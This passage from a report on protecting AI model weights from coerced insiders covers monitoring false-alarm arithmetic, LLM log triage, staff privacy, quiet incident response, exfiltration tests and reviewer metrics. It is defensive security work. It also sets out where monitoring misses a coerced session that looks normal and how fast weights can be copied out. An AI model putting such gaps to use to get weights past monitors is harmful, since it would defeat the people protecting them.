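The company can improve these odds by allowing fewer kinds of behaviour near the weights. At SL4, RAND wants the monitoring system to recognise every communication as one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, and to raise an alert for anything else. This would cause constant alarms on a research server, where people try new things all day, but should cause very few on a server that only loads a model and answers requests.

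Suppose the company moves most work to interfaces that can't expose the weights, leaving 5,000 sessions a year that could expose them. The other assumptions behind the table stay the same.

| Sessions to monitor in a year | False-alarm rate | False alerts in a year | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1 in 6,250 |
| 500,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 1 in 630 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 1 in 64 |
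| 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1 in 7 |

Restricting the work leaves fewer sessions to misjudge and makes each one easier to recognise as normal. The set of permitted behaviours still needs regular pruning. Under RAND's approach, staff add a behaviour once they understand it, so the set can grow like a list of exceptions.

Combining several weak signals also helps. In simulations, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found that behavioural detectors raised far too many alerts by themselves, but became precise when the system gave rare signals more weight and added up the signals for each person or program. For example, a session at 3 a.m. means little by itself, but it warrants a call if it also matches no repair and sends data to a new destination.

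AI companies may want to use language models to read the logs, since a model can read far more of them than an analyst can. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 385 artificial logs, four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four, but one raised considerably more false alarms. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of slightly over 10% for one model. At 10%, the 500,000 sessions in the example would produce 50,000 false alerts. A supplier's claim of high accuracy is very weak evidence that a detector works, because one that never raised an alert would have classified about 99% of the test logs correctly.

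*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten models on 51 days of simulated company records. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts raised very different numbers of false alarms when first sorting the records. In one scenario, an attacker phoned an employee and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the employee. They could easily make the same mistake about a coerced engineer, who would have typed the commands herself. Analysts can use a model to help prioritize alerts, but they shouldn't rely on it to determine who is guilty.

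Monitoring for unusual behaviour doesn't help if the coerced session looks normal. Suppose an engineer's job is to copy models to new servers, and an attacker forces her to request one more copy during working hours. Her laptop, commands and data volume match her past work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who misuses sensitive files directly related to their job, and say that Google relies on other defences for this.

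The example's 80% detection rate is therefore probably too high if the attacker chooses the right employee. At 20%, roughly the share of volunteers that Facade found, only 1 alert in 25,000 would be real and the company would miss four out of five coerced sessions. It would then have to rely mainly on the egress limit and on an independent approver who checks the request against real plans.

### Staff privacy and trust

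At SL3, RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, because this may deter theft, though it will deter few people who steal to protect a threatened child. A better reason to tell them is that employees who discover secret monitoring may stop trusting the security team, and will then be less likely to tell it when someone threatens them.

The company should monitor the protected systems closely and leave private messages and personal accounts alone. Leaving those out weakens security only slightly, since an attacker has to use the protected systems to get the weights. The company should tell staff what it records and how long it keeps the records. It should also log who reads the records, because they show which people work with the weights and when.

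The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would bring information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources staff together in one insider-threat programme. Human resources records can point to conflicts at work, but using them raises privacy concerns. For example, the security team usually doesn't need to know why someone is on sick leave. The lawyers should therefore help decide what the team may see.

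*HBEE* (2026), which simulated how colleagues come to suspect one another, warns that behaviour resembling an insider threat may reflect illness, family trouble, a change of role or neurodivergence. It recommends using flags for such behaviour to decide which cases a person should review first, and never to punish anyone automatically. The evidence comes from simulated employees, but the advice fits the arithmetic above, since almost everyone the system flags will be innocent.

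### Responding without endangering the employee

At SL2, RAND wants a qualified response team on call at all hours. The team can follow the same basic order of steps in most incidents, but must act differently if an attacker may still be with the employee or her family.

| Step | If everyone is safe | If someone may still be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow or stop the action | Block the transfer or command | Hold it in the usual approval queue |
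| 2. End sessions | Cancel session tokens and close open connections | Leave her session open if it can't expose the weights |
| 3. Suspend credentials | Suspend her account, certificates and security keys, and any programs acting for her | Quietly remove dangerous permissions and leave the rest |
| 4. Protect the person and family | Offer a safe place to stay and one person to call | Start immediately, alongside step 1, and use agreed code words |
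| 5. Contact the police | Report the threat as soon as possible | Call immediately, and let the police lead any rescue |
| 6. Preserve evidence | Copy the logs and keep her devices unwiped | Save the logs, and collect the devices later |
| 7. Replace shares and keys | Replace everything she held or could have exposed | Prepare replacements, and switch early only if the attacker won't notice |

When nobody is in danger, speed is the priority. Suppose the system takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, an analyst takes 10 to decide, and cancelling access takes another 5. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a thief can move 150 GB in those 20 minutes, more than half of a 250 GB compressed model. The system should therefore pause unusual transfers automatically and let the analyst decide whether to resume them. Physical alarms also need response deadlines. Thiergart and colleagues' draft sets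 5 minutes for rooms where protected material lies in the open and 15 minutes for rooms where staff lock it away.

Visibly revoking an engineer's access is dangerous when an attacker is watching her screen. If he sees that her account no longer works, he will know that the company has found out, and he may blame her or flee with a hostage. A message that her request is waiting for approval looks routine.

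The company can safely respond quietly only if its other controls strictly limit how much data can leave. Responders can leave a coerced employee's session open for hours while the police find her family, provided the session can send out only a few megabytes without further approval. If it can send out the whole model in half an hour, they have only minutes to choose between the weights and her safety.

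The company should settle that choice beforehand in a written plan. The plan should name the person on duty who decides, list the measures that an attacker won't notice, and specify when the company will cut the connection despite the danger. If the company does cut it, disconnecting everyone on the system is safer than locking one account, because it looks more like an ordinary fault. The attacker may still suspect the coerced insider, so the company should explain the plan to people before they accept privileged access. It should also discuss the plan with the police, who may have good reasons to change it.

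The response team needs phones and a chat service that the engineer's account can't reach. Otherwise, an attacker with her laptop could read the rescue plan in the company's chat.

### Testing the defences

The Frontier Model Forum recommends regular tests of incident response. A test for coercion should start after login, since an attacker who has coerced an insider can already get past that step. At SL3, RAND recommends that a company hire an elite outside team and give it an employee's credentials, along with the design and code of the systems. The team should also test each independent layer of security as if all the others had failed, according to RAND. It might start with an ordinary engineer's account, then use an administrator's, and report how far it got with each.

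A company can also rehearse a coerced login with volunteers who have given informed consent:

1. The volunteer and the testers agree on a word that stops the exercise. Nobody makes real threats or involves the volunteer's family.
2. The company warns the police and one senior responder, so that nobody sends armed officers to an exercise.
3. A tester playing the attacker sits beside the volunteer and tells her which sensitive request to make, using dummy data.
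4. She logs in with her own security key and uses her duress signal.
5. Observers record when the alarm reaches a responder, whether the approver questions the request, and whether anything on her screen gives the alarm away.

The exercise can reveal practical faults, such as an alarm that goes to an unread mailbox or a pop-up that could show a coercer that the employee has reported duress. It can't show how people behave when they are terrified.

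To test revocation, the company can open several sessions with a test account: one in a browser, one on a server, one through a connected business service and one by an AI agent. It then cancels the account and records when the last session stops working, because a thief needs only one live connection. The company should also run the test at night, when fewer people are available.

At SL4, RAND adds tests that try to get data out from inside the protected system. Software placed there continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, and a human team looks for routes the software would miss. Testers should use a file of random data as large as a real model, never the weights themselves. They should agree on the methods and the destination in advance, so that a test doesn't open a route for a real thief.

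A test with few attempts gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the monitoring team catches 16 out of 20 attempts, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Frequent tests give a better estimate and also help with the base-rate problem. If the company in the earlier example ran 50 unannounced tests a year and caught 40 of them, about 1 alert in 14 would come from a test, which would give analysts a reason to take every alert seriously.

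RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests of employees at SL4, although it is unclear how well these predict misconduct. A company could reasonably send a fake recruiter to see whether staff report the approach. It should never fake a threat against an employee or their family, because that would be cruel and an employee might later ignore a real threat as another test.

### What a reviewer can ask for

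An outside reviewer can learn more from a few measurements than from a policy in which the company promises strong monitoring. The company may have to provide some of those measurements in confidence.

| Measure | What should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Number of people who can copy the weights | More than RAND's limit of 20, or nobody knows |
| Number of people who can change that list alone | Anything above zero |
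| Minutes to end every session of one person | Longer than a thief would need to copy a model |
| Share of sensitive sessions with a complete record | Gaps, especially in purpose or data out |
| Number of people who can both reach the weights and delete logs | Anything above zero |
| False alerts per week, and the time analysts spend on each | Analysts close most alerts within seconds |
| Number and age of exceptions to monitoring rules | Old exceptions with no owner |
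| Share of test thefts that monitoring caught | No recent tests, or only tests that staff expected |
| Share of requests refused | No refusals among thousands of requests |

The share of requests refused doesn't reliably show how carefully approvers review them. Approvers who never refuse anything may be approving automatically, or their colleagues may make only good requests. Setting a target for refusals would make the figure useless, because approvers could meet it by refusing harmless requests. A better test is to mix a few deliberately bad requests into the normal ones and count how many the approvers refuse.
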